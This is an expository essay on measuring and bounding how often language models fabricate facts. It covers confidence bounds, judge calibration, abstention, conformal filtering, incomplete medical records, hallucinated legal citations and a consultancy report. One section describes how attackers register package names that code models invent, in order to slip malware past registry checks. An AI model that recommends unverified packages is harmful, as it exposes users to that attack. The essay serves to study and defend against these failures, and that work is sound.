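If the assistant gets through 300 tests without a fabrication, its true rate could still be above zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, deal with the same problem in small clinical trials where no patient has had a particular side effect. If the true rate is π and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a small probability α and solving for π gives the upper limit

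π_u = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 300 tests and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.99 per cent, so an assistant that fabricated in 1 per cent of its answers would pass all 300 tests less than 5 per cent of the time. A common shortcut for 95 per cent confidence is 3/n, which gives 1 per cent here.

| Tests | Failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 18% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
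| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The first row shows why the developer needs extra questions with empty answers, since fifteen successes on such questions are compatible with a failure rate of almost one in five. When the two types of error are scored separately, the table's bounds for an assistant that invents nothing in 300 tests but makes three wrong denials are 1.0 per cent for invented facts and 2.6 per cent for wrong denials.

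The rows with failures use the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method. The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, gives a margin of zero when there are no failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) ran simulations with 100 questions and found that the familiar formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. They prefer two other methods to Clopper-Pearson, whose intervals are wider than necessary, but erring in that direction is reasonable for a safety limit.

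All these figures assume independent tests. Suppose the 300 questions concern only 30 drugs, and the assistant gets either all ten questions about a drug right or all ten wrong. The hospital then has 30 independent tests, and its bound is 9.5 per cent. Asking the same questions again doesn't help much, because it only gives a more precise measure of accuracy on those questions. The hospital needs to know the assistant's accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes from accuracy on a fixed set.

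Trying many versions of a prompt also weakens the result. If a developer tests 20 versions, each on a separate sample of 300 questions, and each has a true fabrication rate of 1 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one produces no fabrications. The developer should test the version it chooses again on fresh questions.

### Fabrications that the checker misses

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of treatments, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from "zero events detected". The same applies to fabrications. If the checkers catch only 80 per cent of them, 300 tests with no detected fabrication give an upper bound on the fabrication rate of about 1.25 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

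Using a language model as the checker allows far more tests but adds false alarms. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for both kinds of mistake by first comparing the judge with human labels on a small sample. If the judge flags a share TPR of the real failures and a share FPR of the good answers, a true failure rate of α appears as a flagged rate of

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

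A judge with a TPR of 80 per cent and an FPR of 3 per cent flags 3.8 per cent of answers from a system that fails 1 per cent of the time, and 3 per cent of answers from a perfect system. Telling these apart requires a very accurate estimate of the FPR. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 answers, and people have labelled 500 good answers and 50 bad ones to calibrate it. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, the system then passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 2.5 per cent of answers, which even a perfect system would be unlikely to achieve.

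For a 1 per cent limit, checking 300 answers by hand can be more useful than having an automatic judge score 10,000. Automatic judges are more helpful when the limit is looser, such as the 25 per cent used in one of the paper's illustrations.

### From claims to whole answers

A bound on the fabrication rate per claim is much weaker than the same bound per response. If errors are independent, the earlier formula shows that a 1 per cent rate per claim leaves at least one fabrication in about 18 per cent of responses with 20 claims. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if every claim in the affected responses is fabricated, to 20 per cent, if no response has more than one fabrication.

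OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for 2025 models, reports error rates per claim and per response. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5 per cent of claims were incorrect and 4.8 per cent of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. Responses averaged about 7.5 claims, so if errors were independent, about 29 per cent of responses would have contained at least one. The two reported rates are close partly because the second counts only major errors. For the older o3 model, the rates were 12.7 and 22.0 per cent.

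A hospital can avoid the conversion by testing whole responses of the length its pharmacists will receive and counting a response as a failure if it contains any fabrication.

### When use is a mixture

An overall rate can hide a large difference between closed and open questions. As an illustration, with invented rates, suppose that 90 per cent of queries are closed and produce a fabrication 0.5 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent are open and produce one 25 per cent of the time. The total is

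0.90 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 25% = 0.45% + 2.5% = 2.95%

Open questions make up a tenth of the queries and cause about 85 per cent of the fabrications. Even if the developer eliminated fabrications from the closed answers, the overall rate would fall only to 2.5 per cent, so this system can't meet a 1 per cent limit while it answers the open questions. Sending all the open questions to a librarian would leave a rate of 0.5 per cent on the remaining queries.

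The average also describes few users. A pharmacist who asks only about the formulary gets a fabrication once in 200 answers, and one who asks only about published interactions gets one once in four. The hospital should therefore test each kind of question separately and publish a bound for each. A random sample of 300 would contain only about 30 open questions, too few for a useful bound on their fabrication rate.

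### Answering only some questions

A system can also lower its error rate by answering only when it is confident, which statisticians call selective prediction. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses two standard measures. If a system gets C answers right and E wrong out of N questions,

coverage = (C + E)/N and risk = E/(C + E)

Raising the confidence that the system requires usually lowers both. A system that never answers has zero coverage, and its risk is undefined.

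Measuring errors as a share of all questions can make a useless filter seem effective. If a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, withholding half the answers at random leaves about 50 wrong, so the rate over all questions falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. But about one in ten of the answers users receive is still wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes this point and recommends comparing systems at the same coverage.

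The better a system's confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, the more questions it can answer while keeping errors under a set limit. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had small models verify their own answers and compared the resulting confidence scores with a baseline score, LL-AVG. When Qwen-7B answered 80 per cent of the science questions in ARC-Challenge, its error rate was 27.1 per cent with self-verification and 36.9 per cent with the baseline. With errors held to 10 per cent, it could answer 46.3 per cent of the questions with self-verification but only 0.9 per cent with the baseline. On TruthfulQA, with 80 per cent of questions answered, self-verification lowered the error rate less, from 44.4 to 39.5 per cent, and another simple score did better.

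A developer needs questions with known answers to turn a confidence score into a guarantee. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate at each threshold, calculates an upper confidence bound on that rate, and chooses the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions and a target error rate of 2 per cent.

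| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed risk | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 | 0 | 0% | 0.7% |
| Medium | 600 | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Loose | 800 | 12 | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The developer would choose the medium threshold because the loose one's true risk could plausibly exceed 2 per cent, even though its observed risk is lower. Since the developer has looked at several thresholds, they should confirm the choice on a fresh sample.

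### Removing doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method that removes doubtful claims from a long answer instead of withholding the whole answer, so the rest can still be used. The method adapts conformal prediction, a general technique for attaching guarantees to any model's output.

1. Have the model answer n calibration questions, and split each answer into separate claims. A person marks every claim as correct or not, and a program gives it a confidence score.
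2. For each answer, find the lowest safe threshold, meaning the lowest cut-off at which every surviving claim is correct and stays so at any higher cut-off.
3. Sort the n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable failure rate.
4. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below this threshold and merge the rest into a reply.

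Suppose an answer has a correct claim with a score of 0.9, a false one with 0.7 and another correct one with 0.4. The safe threshold is just above 0.7, so the method removes the second correct claim along with the false one.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, every claim in the new reply is correct. It requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. With 99 calibration questions, the new question's own safe threshold is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the sorted list. If α is 10 per cent, the method uses the 90th threshold, and the new question's threshold is no higher than that 90 times in 100. A failure rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99 calibration questions, and with exactly 99 the method has to use the highest threshold. One calibration answer containing a very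 confident falsehood could then raise the threshold enough to remove most of the content from every reply.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets and checked the claims by hand. They counted claims they could not verify as errors, though some may have been true. At first, fewer than a third of GPT-4's short biographies were free of errors. The method raised that share to about 80 per cent but removed around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

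The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as questions. When the researchers repeatedly split their data in half, the measured share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation came from measuring on only 25 questions, but a hospital with one small calibration set could still get a system noticeably worse than its target.

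Later work has tried to make the guarantee more specific and the answers more useful. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a version that holds within each group of questions, not just on average. A hospital could use this to keep good results on formulary questions from offsetting bad ones on questions about published studies, though it would need calibration data for each group. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) also filters claims in long answers, but its guarantee is an average over all questions.

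An empty reply counts as correct because it contains no false claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that strict targets produced many empty replies, even though the model had a reference text containing the answer. They propose also reporting how often a reply keeps at least one claim and how often it has enough correct information to answer the question. The filter can only delete claims, so it cannot add a fact missing from the original answer.

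### Exchangeability as a closure assumption

The conformal guarantee depends on a closed-world assumption about questions. The developer assumes the calibration sample represents everything users will ask, so that any kind of question missing from it is at most rare in use. This is reasonable if the sample is random and use stays the same. But a log of last month's questions is more like the traveller's notes than the timetable, because nobody has declared it complete and pharmacists may ask other kinds of questions. The simpler bound from 300 tests depends on the same assumption.

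Suppose the hospital opens a children's ward, and pharmacists begin asking about doses by body weight. None of the 300 test questions covered these, so the earlier success is no evidence about them. If a share s of current questions is of a new kind, and the old bound b still holds for the rest, the overall rate can be as high as

(1 − s) × b + s

because the assistant might fabricate in every answer to the new questions. With b at 1 per cent and s at 3 per cent, the limit rises to about 4 per cent. The hospital can track s by reviewing a sample of recent questions each month, and test the new kind before relying on the assistant for it.

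The mix of questions can also change without any new kind appearing. In the illustration above, if open questions grew from 10 to 20 per cent of use, the overall rate would rise from 2.95 to 5.4 per cent, even though the assistant was no worse at either kind.

Changing the model can break exchangeability even when the questions stay the same. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims that GPT-4 had written, then applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. The share of replies with no false claims could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. In another test, they replaced some true claims in the answers with plausible false ones, and that share dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but far more replies were empty.

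Drift in users' conversations can cause less error than an unrealistic test environment. Williams and colleagues separated the two effects and found that, with a realistic environment, their largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. However, their test conversations came from a recent earlier release, and an older sample could be less representative.

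### What a bound has to state

A pharmacist cannot tell from a percentage alone whether it applies to the question at hand. A usable bound has six parts, and leaving out any one can mislead the reader in a particular way.

| Part | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Population of questions | A reader applies a result for the formulary to published studies |
| Definition of fabrication | A rate per claim passes for a rate per answer, or wrong denials go uncounted |
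| Date of the test | The figure outlives a change in what people ask |
| Model version | A supplier's update replaces the system that passed |
| Sources | A reader assumes the assistant searched a list that it never had |
| Confidence level | "No failures in 30 tests" passes for a failure rate of zero |

The model version should also cover the prompt and the search software, since a change to either can alter the answers. The method of measurement has to stay the same for tests to be comparable. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against live traffic because it had changed its simulation pipeline in the meantime.

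For the formulary, the hospital's statement might read:

> The hospital drew 300 questions at random from those that pharmacists asked about the formulary in November 2026. Two pharmacists checked every answer against that morning's formulary. They counted any answer with an invented fact or a wrong "no" as a fabrication, and found none. With 95 per cent confidence, the assistant fabricates in at most 1 per cent of its answers to such questions. This bound applies to model [version], prompt [version] and search software [version]. It no longer applies if any of these changes, or if a new kind of question appears in the monthly review.

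## High-stakes tasks where the bound fails

The hospital can state a bound for formulary questions because its own committee decides what is on the list. Other high-stakes questions have no committee to decide the answer, such as which drugs a patient actually takes, whether a legal precedent exists, or what is causing an unusual set of symptoms. A system can pass every test its developer sets on such questions and still mislead the people who rely on it.

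### Records that leave things out

When a pharmacist asks whether a new drug interacts with anything the patient takes, a "no" depends on the patient's medication list as well as a drug handbook, and these lists are often incomplete.

*Medication-Related Problems in Liver Transplant Recipients in the Outpatient Setting*, a Dutch study, compared the hospital records of 64 patients with the drugs they actually used. Of these patients, 27 (42 per cent) took at least one drug missing from the record, such as an inhaler that a general practitioner had started. With so few patients, the true share could be from about 30 to 55 per cent, and transplant recipients may have more complicated prescriptions than most people.

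Other lists have similar problems. In *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden*, 78 per cent of patients had at least one discrepancy. Some were errors such as out-of-date prescriptions, which matter less here than missing ones. But 66 per cent of patients had an error among the prescriptions on the list, so missing prescriptions were the only problem for the other 12 per cent. The study attributes the discrepancies to the way the systems exchanged data. Doctors' records sent new prescriptions to the pharmacies' register, but prescribers could not see the register.

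Better software may not fix this. *Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting* describes a randomised trial of a tool for updating medication lists. A pharmacist worked out what each of 224 patients was taking and compared it with the patient's list. The list had no discrepancies for only 7.5 per cent of patients at clinics with the tool and 7.6 per cent at clinics without it. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

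A hospital could miss the problem if it tested its assistant against the medication lists. A drug missing from a list would also be missing from the answer key, so the assistant might get all 300 questions right, which would give a bound of 1 per cent. If the hospital's patients resembled the Dutch group, about four in ten would have an incomplete list. Many of the "no" answers would still be true, since a missing drug might not interact with the new one, but the pharmacist couldn't tell which ones.

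Narrowing the question helps here. The assistant can reply, "Nothing on the medication list interacts with this drug. Ask the patient what else they take." That claim covers only the list, which the hospital can bound. To justify a plain "no", someone would have to do what the trial's pharmacist did and then date the result, as a clinician does when recording "no known allergies". The result would expire the next time anyone prescribed something or the patient bought an over-the-counter remedy.

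A missing diagnosis is harder to deal with, because patients can't report a disease that nobody has found. If a record doesn't mention diabetes, the patient may have tested negative or may never have had the test. A developer who converts such records into a table, with 1 for each recorded diagnosis and 0 everywhere else, has made the closed-world assumption that patients don't have any disease missing from their records. A model trained on that table will tend to treat people who rarely see a doctor as healthy. The withholding rule would stop a system from reporting "no diabetes", but only a blood test can show whether the patient has it.

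### Searching for a precedent

A lawyer who asks a model for a precedent faces much the same problem as the pharmacist who asks for a published study. No search can justify answering that no such case exists, and a model that finds none may invent one.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contained AI-hallucinated material. It listed 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), 1,598 by 9 June 2026 (American Legal Blogger), and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). About two thirds of the cases worldwide come from the United States, which had 1,492 of the 2,184 that Vaquill AI reported in October.

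These totals can't give error rates because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Charlotin writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out fabrications that no court noticed. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. But the recent figures will probably rise as more cases come to light. The database has gained about 1,620 cases since the end of 2025, while the quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so about 230 seem to be older cases that were found late.

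Many filings misdescribe real cases as well as citing invented ones. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, lists ten fabrications of case law, seven misrepresentations and one false quotation. When the court challenged the lawyers, they submitted copies of the missing opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. In an Arizona appeal over Social Security benefits, the judge found that 12 of the 19 cited cases were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Cronkite News (2025) reports that three of the invented citations included the initials of real judges.

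*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million and flags any it can't find. A flagged case may be real but missing from the collection. But a citation gives a specific location in a set of reports, so a lawyer can usually find out whether the case exists. Whether a cited case exists is therefore close to a closed question, unlike whether any case supports the lawyer's argument.

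Such a check would have caught the imaginary precedent that a senior crown prosecutor cited in an English court. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the precedent came from an AI response during an internet search.

The service doesn't check whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for. Hicks advises reading the case to check that. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, the defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the other side's lawyer admitted using AI and filed a corrected version the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

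Requiring a research tool to cite only cases its search returns, and to report when that search finds none, would have prevented the invented cases. The tool can still misread the cases it finds, as the commercial legal tools did, and a lawyer with a deadline still needs an argument even when the search finds none.

### The KPMG report

The same two errors appeared in an October 2025 report by the consulting firm KPMG on customer service and AI agents. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations. Five were accurate. Another 28 had a wrong title or other wrong details but pointed to a source GPTZero could identify, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also judged whether each of the 33 identifiable sources supported the claim attached to it. Its individual verdicts add up as follows.

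| Citation | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

If KPMG had kept only the accurate citations, it would have thrown out 11 claims that had a good source and kept four that didn't have full support. Five citations are too few to show whether accurate citations are more reliable, but accuracy didn't guarantee support.

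Some mismatches are easy to see once someone opens the source. KPMG described the Austrian electricity company Verbund as using AI agents, but the best match for the citation is a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, and it doesn't mention agents. The source for a claim about AI agents on a Japanese railway was a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. The "agents" in a source about the telecoms company KPN were human employees.

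GPTZero has an interest in finding errors because it sells a citation checker, and it counts a paraphrased title as a possible hallucination. But the Financial Times verified the errors in KPMG's report, and UBS, the NHS and the other organisations named disputed the claims about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. It remains unconfirmed how much of the report AI wrote, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026).

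GPTZero suspects that somebody asked an AI research tool to find companies using AI agents in different countries. That request implies that examples exist. KPMG could have narrowed it by checking one source at a time, asking "Does this press release state that Verbund uses AI agents?" and accepting "no" as an answer. Some countries might then have had no case study. Although a "not found" rule is easy to write, a firm that wants a case study for every country may be tempted to ignore it.

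The report's claims have since spread to news stories, and GPTZero shows ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report. Someone who searches for evidence of those claims may now find a source that looks reputable. A system that correctly follows the rule and answers "yes" when it finds a supporting entry would repeat the error.

### Names that outsiders can register

This problem is worse with software packages, because someone can deliberately create a package that a model invented. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2 per cent of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7 per cent of those named by open-source models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. Spracklen and colleagues warn that attackers can register these names to get harmful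 software past a registry check.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with five newer models. They invented between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned, and all five invented the same 104 names. To confirm that a name was absent, Churilov queried the live registry by two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the methods disagreed or a query failed, the name counted as unknown. Earlier versions of the study had relied on old lists of packages and counted some correct code as hallucinated. Fixing these errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

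About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 names the models had invented were in a registry, and at least one of those had contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to stop attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

A registry lookup would therefore still have rejected about 99 per cent of the invented names. But an attacker can choose the names most likely to do harm, so the remaining 1 per cent aren't a random sample of mistakes, and this breaks the exchangeability that a bound depends on. This can happen without any change to the model, the prompt, the search software or the questions people ask, so a reader couldn't tell from the hospital's sample statement that the bound no longer held.

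Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the hallucinated packages their detector flagged were already in the Python registry, as poor imitations of well-known projects. This share is much higher than Churilov's because they counted suspicious packages that existed, while Churilov counted only names that were absent when the model wrote them. Raj and Sahu's detector adds a second check, which estimates from the name and the registry's data whether a package is suspect. This check can flag legitimate packages or miss suspect ones.

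Giving a model retrieved information reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieval cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7 to 11.5 per cent across the models tested.

Anyone can add packages to the Python and JavaScript registries, and Churilov notes that neither reviews first uploads. An organisation can narrow the task by allowing only the packages and versions on its own approved list. As with the formulary, somebody in the organisation reviews each package before it is added. Programmers then have to wait for approval, and the reviewers can miss harmful code, but an outsider can no longer get an invented name accepted just by registering it.

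### Events after the training data end

A model's training data also ends at a certain date. If a user mentions a later event, the model may apply negation as failure to its own memory and reply that the event never happened, because the model has no record of it. For example, a model whose training data ended in May 2026 contains nothing about GPTZero's findings on KPMG, and if asked about them, it might deny that any such investigation exists.

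The earlier formula for false denials shows how little such a "no" is worth. The record contains none of the later events, so r is zero, and the share of "no" answers that are wrong becomes

π(1 − 0) / (π(1 − 0) + 1 − π) = π

which is simply the share of the claims that are true. If half of the recent drug withdrawals that pharmacists ask about really happened, half of the denials will be wrong. The model might as well have answered "no" without checking its memory.

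The end date of a model's training data is rarely a sharp boundary. People keep writing about an event for months or years, so the data is likely to contain relatively little about the last few months before that date, and the model can also deny events from those months.

Both narrowing and a "not found" rule work well here. The developer can forbid the system from denying something based on memory alone and have the software look up drug withdrawals in the regulator's current list. If that list is complete and a drug isn't on it, the system can answer "no" and include a date. No such list exists for news in general, so the system should report only what its search found.

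### Answers that go beyond the sources

A doctor might ask what could explain a patient's fever, rash and joint pain when the record contains no diagnosis. A system following a strict withholding rule would always answer "not established", and the doctor would learn nothing. Bowen Xu's objection that abstention gives up generalisation applies fully to tasks like this.

Part of the answer is still closed. The assistant might reply that the patient has a fever, a rash and a raised white cell count, and that an infection is one possible cause. A program can check the three findings against the record and reject any that aren't there. The cause is an inference, but it isn't a fabrication if the assistant labels it as a possibility.

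The hospital could then truthfully state that at most 1 per cent of answers contain an invented finding, even if the suggested causes were wrong half the time. A bound on fabrication is therefore a poor measure of a diagnostic assistant, and could reassure people about invented findings when the diagnoses are often wrong.

Legal argument has the same problem. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments or conceded points unnecessarily. A citator, a service that tracks which decisions still stand, can be used to catch the first kind of error, but there is no similar list of the arguments a client should have kept.

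The hospital could try to measure how often the suggestions are right. Later tests will confirm or rule out some diagnoses, but doctors don't test for every possibility, and the patients they do test are not a random sample. In research, nobody knows whether a new hypothesis is right until somebody does the experiment.

### When to accept some error

One response is to accept that some suggestions will be wrong and have a person review them all. Let a right suggestion be worth one point, and let a wrong one that gets past the reviewer cost L points. If a share q of suggestions are right, the reviewer catches a share d of the wrong ones without rejecting any right ones, and each review costs k, the system is worth using when

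q > (1 − q)(1 − d)L + k

Suppose, hypothetically, that 70 per cent of suggestions are right, an uncaught error subtracts 9 points and a review subtracts 0.1. The reviewer then has to catch at least 78 per cent of the errors. If an uncaught error subtracts 100 points, the reviewer has to catch at least 98 per cent.

Some tasks can meet such a standard. A doctor may be able to confirm or exclude a suggested infection with a cheap blood test before treating it, so a wrong suggestion does little harm and a right one may save weeks. The alternative to the system also matters. A doctor working alone misses diagnoses too, and Hicks points out that people often use AI for legal work because they can't get a lawyer. Refusing to deploy a system because it sometimes errs can leave them without help, when they might be better off with an imperfect draft, provided they look up every case in it.

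Reviewers often don't check the work carefully enough. KPMG expects its staff to validate content and verify sources, according to a statement quoted by Going Concern, yet the report was released with errors. More than 800 of the cases in Charlotin's database involve licensed lawyers, who have a professional duty to check what they file. The lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* left the false descriptions in place even after receiving a list of complaints from the other side.

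These examples can't show how often review works, because the database leaves out lawyers who delete invented cases before filing. They do show that a policy of human review is no evidence that anyone carried it out. A hospital that wants to rely on reviewers should measure d directly, for example by inserting known errors into past cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch all of 60 planted errors, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that they miss no more than about 5 per cent of errors like those. To support the 98 per cent figure with the same confidence, they would have to catch all of 149 planted errors.

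Errors may also harm people who had no say in the decision. An invented precedent wastes the time of the court and the other party, and a wrong diagnosis harms the patient. Someone who weighs only the time they save against their own embarrassment will set L too low.

The case against deployment is strongest when the reviewer cannot independently check an answer before acting on it. Suppose an unconscious patient arrives in an emergency department, and the assistant reports that a drug is safe with everything the patient takes. The medication list may be incomplete, and the doctor has minutes to decide. Without the assistant's answer, the doctor would at least know that the drug's safety was uncertain, and might phone a relative or choose a drug with fewer interactions.
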